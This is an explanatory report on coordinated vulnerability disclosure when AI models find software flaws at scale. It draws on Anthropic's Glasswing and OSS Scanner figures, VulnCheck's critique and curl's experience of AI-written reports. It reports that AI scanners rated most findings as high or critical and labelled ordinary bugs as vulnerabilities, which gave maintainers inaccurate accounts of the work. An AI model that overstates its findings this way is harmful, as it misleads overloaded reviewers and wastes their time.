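# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure when AI finds software flaws at scale

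## How a software flaw is reported, fixed and published

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a software flaw privately to the people who can fix it, giving them time to do so, and then publishing the details. A flaw here means a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can use to do something the software's owner did not allow. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. Researchers, software companies, volunteers and government-funded bodies each handle part of the system, mostly by convention, and nobody runs the whole. They settled on those conventions when finding a serious flaw could take a skilled person weeks.

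### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In an invented example, two volunteers, called maintainers, look after a small open-source library in their evenings. The library reads image files, and it has a flaw that lets an attacker use a specially made image to take control of the program that opens it. Several hundred products include the library's code, among them a web browser and the viewer that a hospital uses for its scans. The library is "upstream" of these products, the products are "downstream" of the library, and a company that ships a product is its "vendor".

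A researcher finds the flaw, though the finder can also be a company or an AI system. Who pays for her time depends on whose code it is. Large vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid report. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. The image library offers no bounty, so she is paid only if her employer covers the work. Before she tells anyone, she has to check that the flaw is real, usually by building an input that triggers it.

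She then writes privately to the maintainers. If they do not answer, or if many vendors ship the code, she can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department was funding the center in 2000, according to *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000). Under CERT/CC's published procedure, its staff check the report and may turn down even a valid one if the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept it, they contact the vendor and set an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret. The embargo typically ends 45 days after the first attempt at contact. Finders who work without a coordinator set their own disclosure deadline, commonly 90 days. Embargoes and deadlines both rest on agreement, so although CERT/CC has the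 final say over its own publications, the finder remains free to publish whenever she likes.

The maintainers first triage the report, deciding whether it is real, new and serious, and who should handle it. A large vendor pays a product security incident response team to do this. At the library, the two volunteers do it themselves, and they also write the fix, test it and prepare the release. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Where they can, CERT/CC and the maintainers give downstream vendors the fix before publication, so that the browser and the hospital's viewer are not still open to attack when the details come out. Each of those vendors pays its own engineers to build and test an update.

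The flaw also needs a unique identifier that everyone can use, which it gets from a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public catalogue entry for a single vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations authorised to assign these identifiers within a set scope. A vendor that is a CNA assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products. The two volunteers are not a CNA, so CERT/CC assigns the identifier. One to two weeks before the agreed date, CERT/CC shows a draft advisory to the finder and the maintainers. On that date, the maintainers release the fixed version with an advisory that explains the problem and where to get the fix, and CERT/CC may publish its own notice. The record goes into the CVE List, which the US government has long funded.

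The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then publishes an entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). When it can keep up with the workload, it also adds a severity score, the type of defect and the products affected. This step, called enrichment, lets the hospital's scanning software match the entry to the viewer on its machines. US taxpayers fund the work.

The fix protects people only once it is installed, which is the last step. The hospital's IT staff must test and install the new viewer, at the hospital's expense. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies sometimes took more than six months to install a client-software patch on 90% of machines.

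The browser company and the hospital both depend on the volunteers' work, but neither pays for it. CERT/CC can decline a report when it is short of staff, but if the volunteers ignore one, the details become public at the deadline without a fix.

### Publishing at once, never, or after a delay

*Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (Schneier, 2007) calls software flaws largely an externality, because the harm falls on users while the vendor mostly sees a publicity problem. What finders do with a flaw affects how large that problem is and how soon it arrives.

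If finders report flaws privately and never publish them, the vendor can delay a fix indefinitely with almost no consequences. Schneier writes that vendors ignored private reports, sometimes threatened researchers with legal action, and dismissed flaws as "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. Schneier was arguing a case and measured nothing, but the incentive to delay is clear enough. Users cannot guard against a flaw they have never heard of, and they stay safe only as long as no attacker finds it. Research that Lbath and colleagues cite found that attacks on zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers use before a fix is available, lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

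Full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once, gives the vendor a strong reason to hurry and lets the hospital switch off its viewer the same afternoon. But attackers also read the details before a fix exists. According to Mosk, a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. A 1999 article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, presents the advocates' reply that when one person finds a flaw, someone else has probably found it already or soon will. On this view, publishing the details adds little risk for users and warns them about the flaw.

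Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before a set date, after which the details are published whether or not a fix exists. Schneier thought this a good idea only if the threat of publication stays credible, since a vendor that expects silence has no more reason to act than it had under secrecy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 finding by Arora and colleagues that outside disclosure greatly accelerated the release of patches. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends a 45-day delay against critics on both sides. It argues that large organisations already find 45 days tough and that a shorter limit would not realistically help, but that with no limit, finders often feel they have no choice but to publish on their own to make the vendor act.

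The delay still puts users at risk, because the hospital runs the flawed viewer during the embargo without any warning. Whether that risk is justified depends mostly on how likely parallel discovery is, meaning that two or more parties find the same flaw independently. One estimate, again in Lbath and colleagues, is that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If the rate is steady, the chance of a rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. A chance that low justifies a private head start for nearly every flaw, but the argument from 1999 would be much stronger if the chance were one in three.

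### From mailing lists to international standards

In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm that used several known vulnerabilities and infected several thousand computers, as Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts. CERT/CC was founded the same year and, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, has coordinated disclosures ever since. A private mailing list called Zardoz started in 1989. Its members discussed new flaws, though the more cautious ones only hinted at what they had found.

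Outsiders resented CERT's secrecy. In December 1994 Littlefield (1994) complained that CERT told only the affected vendors about a flaw, and that everyone else heard nothing until an intruder used it against them or a fix appeared months or years later. He posted this on Bugtraq, a public mailing list that Scott Chasin had founded in November 1993. Anyone could post there, and the list was unmoderated until June 1995. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes Bugtraq as a major node of the full disclosure movement. Opponents of full disclosure replied that publishing flaws helped attackers and that using publication to pressure vendors amounted to extortion.

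Microsoft became the campaign's main target. In 1997 a free-software developer, Jeremy Allison, released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft said the problem was not a security flaw. The company then faced several years of public embarrassment. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security its highest priority, and Microsoft later hired some of the hackers who had attacked it. Goerzen and Coleman credit the campaign with the change. This is only one case, but it matches Schneier's account of what makes a vendor act.

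CERT/CC took the middle course in October 2000. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), a message sent to Bugtraq, set out the rule that from 9 October the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions in cases such as active exploitation or a flaw in an established standard. Critics thought the rule too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting for the vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who could attack much sooner than 45 days. CERT/CC's current policy states the rule in nearly the same words.

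The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later wrote the practice down in two standards, issued jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, meaning how a vendor receives reports from outside and tells users about fixes. It first appeared in 2014, and ISO (2018) lists the second edition as current but due for revision. ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, the vendor's internal work. It dates from 2013, and the edition of ISO (2019) divides that work into preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release. The same edition calls for top management to make sure that resources are available, and it describes a response team with staff and a mission. This doesn't fit the two volunteers, who have no top management. Both standards are addressed to vendors, but much of the code that vendors ship comes from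 people who don't resemble a vendor at all.

### When finding flaws was the hard part

Every part of this system depends on the discovery of serious flaws being slow, skilled and rare. Two volunteers can handle the reports if only a few arrive each year. An embargo is safe if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before it ends. A hospital can install every important fix if there are not too many. Mosk writes that the search for vulnerabilities was long "slow, expensive, and skilled human work", and Lbath and colleagues write that coordinated disclosure "presumes that discovery is scarce". While discovery was scarce, a better way of finding flaws was nearly always beneficial.

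In early 2024, Lbath and colleagues found, language models were carrying out single, human-specified steps; by October 2025, AI agents could find, prove and patch flaws in real software without human intervention. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. It withheld the model from general release because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), such models can surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model, for defensive work, to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would get access from 2 June. Anthropic also promised participants usage credits worth as much as $100 million,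 and it set aside $4 million to donate to groups that work on open-source security. Within weeks, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. Finding flaws also seems to require less skill than before. In 2026, when the number of CVE records more than doubled, 70% of the credits to finders went to people or teams with no earlier credit, up from 51% in 2025, although few records name the tool used to find the flaw.

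### A line of queues

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also puts the bottleneck after discovery, and proposes judging AI tools by accepted security improvement per dollar and per maintainer-hour instead of by the number of reports they produce. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, states the problem as a queue. Let B be the number of known flaws that an organisation has not yet fixed. Then

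dB/dt = a − r

where a is the rate at which flaws that need action arrive and r is the rate at which staff fix them. Staff cannot fix more than their capacity, μ, so over the long run the backlog stays under control only if average arrivals stay below average capacity. A team that receives ten reports a week and closes eight has 104 open after a year. Each new report waits longer than the one before, and a serious one can wait behind trivial ones unless somebody has time to sort them.

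Arrivals in the model are the product of four things: the number of hidden flaws, the normal rate of finding them, the share that need action, and a factor k for how much AI speeds up the search. The critical value of k is capacity divided by the arrivals that would occur without AI. An organisation that was using half its capacity can therefore absorb at most a doubling of discovery. A surge may pass as finders use up the old flaws, but new code keeps adding more, which stops arrivals from falling below a certain level. Faghani's results come from simulation, not from a real organisation's records. The condition itself is little more than arithmetic, and it applies to a volunteer's inbox as well as to a corporate repair team.

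Speeding up any one stage of handling a software flaw moves the queue to the next stage, and users don't benefit until the flaw has passed through the last one.

| Stage | What arrives | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Possible flaws from a person or an AI system | Confirmed flaws, ready to report |
| Triage | Reports from every finder | Flaws that the maintainer accepts |
| Fixing under embargo | Accepted flaws | Tested fixes |
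| Downstream coordination | The upstream fix | Updates for the products that include the code |
| Identification and publication | Flaws close to their disclosure date | CVE records and advisories |
| Enrichment | CVE records | Records with severity, type and product data |
| Installation | Released fixes | Machines without the flaw |

At each stage the question is whether work leaves as fast as it arrives.

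## Checking and pacing AI findings before they are reported

An AI system that scans the image library from the earlier example may list forty crashes and suspected flaws after one night, and its owner may be scanning a thousand other projects. These findings are only candidates until somebody checks them, and the two volunteers have to do any checking that the finder skips.

### Turning a candidate into a report

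The finder first reproduces the flaw, until the same image file makes the library's current version fail every time. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. He writes on the blog where he published *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that reproducing a flaw was once a complicated part of a reporter's work but now takes "a prompt or two". Reproducing the flaw also saves the recipient time. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption library is among the most widely used, as saying that an engineer can verify a report right away if it comes with a real exploit.

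A crash is a vulnerability only if an attacker can cause it and gains something by doing so, so the finder must next show both. If the library crashes only when the calling program passes it a nonsensical buffer size, an attacker cannot trigger the crash with an image, and the volunteers will treat it as an ordinary bug. AI systems are still poor at this step. Stenberg describes models that combine options no real program would use together and then present the result as a vulnerability, though he adds that human reporters also misjudge what counts as one.

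The finder next has to check for duplicates. One missing length check can cause a dozen different crashes, which an AI system may log as a dozen flaws. The finder also has to search the project's advisories and recent changes, in case somebody has already reported or fixed the problem.

The finder must then send the report to the right place. Most projects take security reports at a private address or through a private form on GitHub, the site that hosts much open-source code. But the channel can depend on the flaw's severity. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked finders to post low- and medium-severity reports in its public issue tracker and to send only more serious ones privately. A finder that misjudges the severity of a curl flaw can therefore pick the wrong channel.

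The report should be short. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and the good ones open with a person's brief explanation of the problem. A proposed fix also helps if the finder has tested it with the triggering input and run the project's own tests. An untested fix can do harm. One report that curl received in November 2026 had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

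Finally, the finder decides how many reports to send at once. If all forty candidates pass the checks and the volunteers can fix one a week, the last will wait about nine months whether the finder sends the reports together or gradually. Sending them together lets the volunteers see every flaw and fix the worst first, but they have to read all forty reports to do that, which leaves less time for fixing.

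### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for reporting flaws in other people's software, and both provide for human review of AI findings before they are reported. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed a finding before the company sends it, and the company labels reports of flaws that AI discovered. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every automated discovery for accuracy, reproducibility and quality. If an engineer found the flaw by hand, a second engineer reviews it.

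Anthropic and OpenAI differ more on fixes. Anthropic includes any candidate patch its tools produce, labels where the patch came from and offers to work with the maintainer on a version fit for release. OpenAI says its reports typically contain the impact, the affected versions, steps to reproduce the flaw and, where feasible, a ready-made environment for doing so, but it does not mention a fix. It does more in *Patch the Planet*, a programme it built with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them and then help write patches and tests.

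The policies differ most on how many reports to send at once. Anthropic promises not to send a project a large batch without first trying to agree on a pace that its maintainers can sustain. It exempts flaws that attackers are already using, which makes sense because the attacks can continue while a report is held back. OpenAI has no equivalent rule. One of its principles is "high scale, low friction", which it explains as sending validated reports that the recipient can act on. OpenAI's policy would therefore allow someone to send the two volunteers forty valid reports in one morning without trying to agree on a pace first, which Anthropic's would not.

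Both companies' rules leave them room to deviate. Anthropic qualifies its central promise about human review with the word "generally", and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from its policy, which it expects to change substantially as security research becomes more automated. No outside body enforces either set of rules. What the companies do matters more than what their rules say, and Anthropic has published enough figures to check its practice.

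### From 37,966 candidates to 629 known fixes

On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks what its Claude models have found in open-source software. Some candidates go to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report on those they confirm. Others go straight to maintainers. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
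|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly, without the same check | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| All reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
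| Known to be patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

The number of findings first drops sharply at review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step, and drops sharply again between confirmation and reporting. Some 4,100 more findings have passed review than have been reported by that route. Some may be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. By its own account, it was holding 827 confirmed flaws in May that it rated high or critical, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

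Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the reports directly to maintainers, and it warns that these may contain false positives. By May it had sent 1,129 this way, which it said it sometimes did at maintainers' request. By November it listed such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it reports directly, and it does not say what share of the direct reports maintainers had requested. Unless its own staff checked most of the 3,225 reports, its promise that a person has generally confirmed each report no longer matches its practice.

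The backlog is still growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by 14,947 and the number reported by 3,491, or more than four new candidates for each report. In the queue model, this means arrivals are well ahead of capacity before any maintainer is involved.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 94% rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A finding can count toward the rate and still be of no use to the project. The rate also doesn't measure severity. By May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were still rated high or critical after review. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among findings rated by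 both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Reviewers use severity to decide which flaws to handle first, so a model that rates nearly everything as urgent gives them little help.

The number of patches was low partly because maintainers had only just received some of the reports, and because Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about. Anthropic noted in May that some projects fix flaws without an advisory, so it has to search for those patches itself. But it also conceded that the low number reflected a real problem, since its reports were adding work for people who were already overloaded.

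### Why VulnCheck finds only 217 fixes

A week after the November update, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the same Patrick Garrity. It compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a success rate of 0.6%, and called the result "a staggering failure".

The larger number is Anthropic's own count of candidates, which it defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. Maintainers could not have fixed the roughly 33,000 candidates they had not received, so the 5,087 reported are a better basis for judging how they respond. VulnCheck's comparison is still fair as a judgement on the whole programme.

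The smaller number comes from a public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the totals, with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company has not altered them. Anthropic adds the project's name and the identifiers only when the disclosure window closes.

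VulnCheck counted the ledger entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which it knows of a released fix. Anthropic generally waits a while after a fix is released before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. A flaw can therefore be in the total before the ledger shows it as fixed. This probably explains most of the gap, but Anthropic has not reconciled the two figures. In September Garrity found a similar mismatch, with 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. The trend also depends a good deal on which list is used, since fixes rose by 15 in VulnCheck's count and by 208 on the dashboard between the September and November posts.

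VulnCheck also describes 7,349 findings as "made public". That is the total number of ledger entries, and for most of them the public can see a hash, a status and some severity ratings, but not which software has the flaw. Subtracting the 5,087 reported findings, about 1,660 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings leaves fewer than 200 that Anthropic had not yet sent.

The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, mostly because of a clean-up that also lowered three of the dashboard's totals. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. It puts findings that repeat an issue already known to others under "withdrawn", along with retracted findings and entries that it edited. VulnCheck took the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held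 on to them, but those cases would fall under "withdrawn". The clean-up did reveal a different problem, because many of the duplicates had already been reported, which means Anthropic had been sending maintainers the same flaw more than once.

Both companies have an interest in how these figures look. Anthropic is reporting on its own programme, chose the firms that review the findings and sells the models that produce them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, including data on which flaws attackers are using. It says that only 2 of the 442 CVE records it traces to Anthropic describe flaws that attackers have exploited, which may mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that the fixes arrived in time.

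### Holding findings back, or sending them unchecked

When review is the bottleneck, a finder can hold its candidates until somebody has checked them or send them on unchecked.

Holding findings back leaves users exposed to flaws that somebody already knows about. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity calculated in June that at the pace of the first two months, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send its 23,019 candidates to maintainers. At the pace since then, the candidates still unsent in November would take roughly four years, even if Anthropic stopped scanning. Many would fail review, which would reduce the number of reports but not the work of checking. At the earlier estimate of a 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate, somebody else would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that waited the full four years. That estimate predates the use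 of AI tools to search the same code, so the true chance is probably higher. By September, maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, which did no harm, but an attacker who found the same flaw would leave it unpatched.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings with no human review. Maintainers can say what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave. Pogorelec describes an early trial in which penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems, assessed 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. At that rate,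 about seven of every eight reports a maintainer read would meet the standard, and human review would mostly add delay.

The curl project, by contrast, enrolled at the end of October and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email on 5 November, along with reports of 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the vulnerability reports on GitHub over several days to soften the impact on his team. When VulnCheck looked on 9 November, curl had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 of those as vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had nine left to assess. By the time Stenberg wrote up the whole batch, the team had confirmed five vulnerabilities, all low severity. Another 36 reports described real bugs with no security impact, three described things that were not bugs, and one was the report that had the problem backwards.

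A "rejected" report could still be useful, as 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but said they classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. About 80% described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, compared with an average of about 43% for reports to curl earlier in the year. Some of the difference arose because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as low severity. Still, curl's maintainers had to assess nine reports for each vulnerability they confirmed. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote, and he said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

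Anthropic's 94% and the curl figure measure different things, although VulnCheck cites curl as a reason to doubt the 94%. The outside firms concentrate on findings that look serious, whereas Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the 45 curl reports as low. Together, the trial and the curl batch suggest that unreviewed reports are worth sending when the model rates a flaw as serious and much less so when it does not, because nearly all the work on low-rated findings is deciding whether there is a vulnerability at all. An earlier report to curl fits this, though one case proves little. Shortly before the batch arrived, the project had fixed one of its worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a flaw that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found it with the same scanner, picked it out individually, and reported it with a complete environment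 for reproducing it.

Refusing the batch might not have saved curl the work. Stenberg thinks that without curl's request for the reports, other people with capable models would probably have found the same problems and reported them one at a time. This is the best argument for releasing findings early, and it is strongest for popular projects that many people are already scanning.

The finder can also pay for more people. In Patch the Planet, a Trail of Bits engineer spends a full week on each project, sorting the bugs and writing fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 proposed code changes at the June launch, by which time projects had accepted 37 changes. A later tally lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, with 466 fixes merged and 213 more proposed. The merged share is 23%, compared with 12% for Anthropic, although the two programmes cover different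 projects and Trail of Bits includes reports that were closed during triage. The higher share is consistent with the idea that supplying patches gets bugs fixed faster, but two thirds of the potential bugs listed still had no fix merged or proposed.

Large organisations can avoid much of the problem by scanning their own code. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 230 of its repositories in three days. According to *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the foundation's security team then passed the findings to the projects through its usual disclosure process. Because the people checking the findings and those fixing the flaws belonged to the same organisation, they could set the pace together.

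The two volunteers have no foundation supporting them, and OSS Scanner is not meant for them either, since Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes it as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A project that cannot keep up has to wait for human review, and its maintainers do not know what the model has found until a reviewer reaches the project's candidate flaws.

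## Sorting the reports that arrive

The people who receive a report cannot see how carefully its finder checked it, so they check it themselves before fixing anything. This checking, called triage, takes work whether the report is true or false.

### From the inbox to a verdict

Seven experienced maintainers share curl's security inbox, and on average one of them answers a new report within the hour, as Stenberg explained in autumn 2025. They check whether the report describes a fault at all, because behaviour the documentation warns about is rarely a vulnerability. They also look for earlier reports of the same fault, run the finder's test if there is one, and send the finder questions. They close most reports because nothing in them affects security, and move ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker. For the small share that are vulnerabilities, they agree on a severity with the finder and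 draft a patch, partly to make sure they have understood the flaw. A verdict can take a few hours or several days.

A company's response team also has to work out which product a flaw is in and which engineers maintain that code. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA said this becomes difficult at high volume. Ken Williams of Broadcom, which makes chips and business software, said companies receive outside reports of flaws they had found themselves months earlier, so somebody has to match the reports to the earlier findings.

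Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that one report takes three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight reports arrived in one week that summer, and some team members may have only three hours a week to work on curl.

A true report with a working test can be quicker to judge than a false one, because rejecting a false report requires someone to follow its reasoning to the step that fails. If a finder tells the two volunteers who maintain the image library that a long file name overflows its memory, they have to trace every route a file name can take to that code before they can say that none is dangerous.

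The finder may not accept the verdict either. Late in 2025 somebody reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address whose host name starts with a dot. The curl team fixed the bug but declined to call it a vulnerability, because the internet's naming system does not allow such names. According to Stenberg, the finder appealed in February 2026 to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times before agreeing with the team on 24 June.

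Even experienced maintainers change their minds about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg described confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then withdrawing it as "just a bug". After the team has judged a report, a true one takes far more work than a false one, because the team still has to write the patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and write an advisory.

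### From invented flaws to accurate reports

In May 2025 curl began asking every finder whether AI had helped with the report. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, as saying at the time that the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI's help. Maintainers called the bad ones "slop". In the RedMonk interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg said that a report with some substance used to mean that its author had spent time thinking and testing. Now, he said, a sender could produce one with no effort, and the team still lost a couple of hours on it.

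By early July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions to curl were AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. But AI tools were already useful to people who knew how to use them. That October, the curl project finished reviewing 809 potential issues from two AI security tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025, about 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real problems, and the project fixed them.

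At the end of January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty. By July 2025 the programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities since 2019, but it also gave people a reason to send in guesses. Reports fell in the first two weeks, although Stenberg warned in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 against reading much into this. The project had also moved its vulnerability reporting from HackerOne, a commercial platform for handling such reports, to GitHub, where it still received some slop. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

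The reports changed from March onward. In April, Stenberg declared the slop era over in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and nearly every report showed signs of AI.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
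| Autumn 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | Not stated |
| March and April 2026 | 7 in one April week | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not stated |

At these rates, the curl team went from confirming about one vulnerability every ten weeks to about one a week, while the number of reports it rejected roughly tripled. The rise in quality therefore added work, both in handling real vulnerabilities and in rejecting other reports. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

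When a reader asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the project had dropped its bounty and switched platforms twice, so curl's figures alone cannot show which change mattered. Stenberg also polled other maintainers on Mastodon, and people from dozens of large projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, described the same trend. Those projects had not all changed their bounties at the same time, so better tools are the likelier cause.

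Most of the new reports still do not describe vulnerabilities. In the April week with seven reports, the team confirmed one, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 11 April 2026 that many recent reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Reports also arrive in bursts. On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 within 24 hours. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 18 May 2026 that two years earlier, that many would have arrived over two months. The team tries to clear each burst quickly because it does not know when the next will come.

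In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he was spending nearly all his working days on security reports, that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he worried about his teammates. He thought the strain was mainly mental, since the team could in principle ignore the reports but felt responsible for software with an estimated thirty billion installations. In October he rejected advice to "ignore the slop", because the reports were typically accurate and ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed, whoever found it.

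### What people said at the July 2026 forum

The CVE Program held an online forum on 30 July 2026 to find out whether others had the same experience. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and hundreds answered poll questions. Of these, 49% worked on receiving and validating reports and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE identifiers, with some doing both. The sample therefore skewed towards people whose workload rises when more reports arrive.

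Participants agreed strongly that AI had increased their work, and they said the current pace was hard to sustain. In written comments, some described receiving ten times as many reports as before, or hundreds of issues from a vendor in a single delivery. Researchers tended to say that automation helped, while open-source maintainers reported little reduction in manual effort.

Duplicate reports were one of the most common complaints. Two finders who run similar tools on the same code are likely to find the same flaws, and each may describe them differently over several pages. Somebody then has to read both reports closely enough to see that one fix covers them. The second report does suggest that the flaw is easy to find and that an attacker may find it too.

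The participants disagreed about quality. Many said it had dropped sharply, and complained of false positives, long-windedness and reports that ignored what a product is meant to protect against. Others said it had recently improved, especially the proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw works. The organisers explained this by saying that obvious slop has given way to polished reports that take just as long to check. They also suggested that teams with strict filters see better reports than teams with an open inbox. The reports curl receives now describe the code accurately but are still usually wrong about whether a fault is a vulnerability, which supports the first explanation.

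Speakers also disagreed about how worried people should be. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that words such as "apocalypse" do harm, that the CVE catalogue is growing partly because reporting has improved, and that only a small fraction of its entries need urgent action. That reassures a hospital that reads the catalogue, but a maintainer has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

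The poll's two hosts treated it as a trial run for a larger survey. It recorded opinions rather than measuring hours of work before and after, so it is much better evidence that workloads have grown than of how much they have grown. A few participants had noticed no meaningful change.

### Thirty reports and forty hours

Faghani's condition, that average arrivals stay below average capacity, applies to triage as well as repair. Suppose a sponsor pays one person to sort the image library's reports for 40 hours a week, and each report takes three hours.

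| Reports a week | Filter | Hours needed | Weekly growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 30 | None |
| 30 | None | 90 | About 17 |
| 30 | Removes 15 | 51 | About 4 |
| 30 | Removes 19 | 39 | None |

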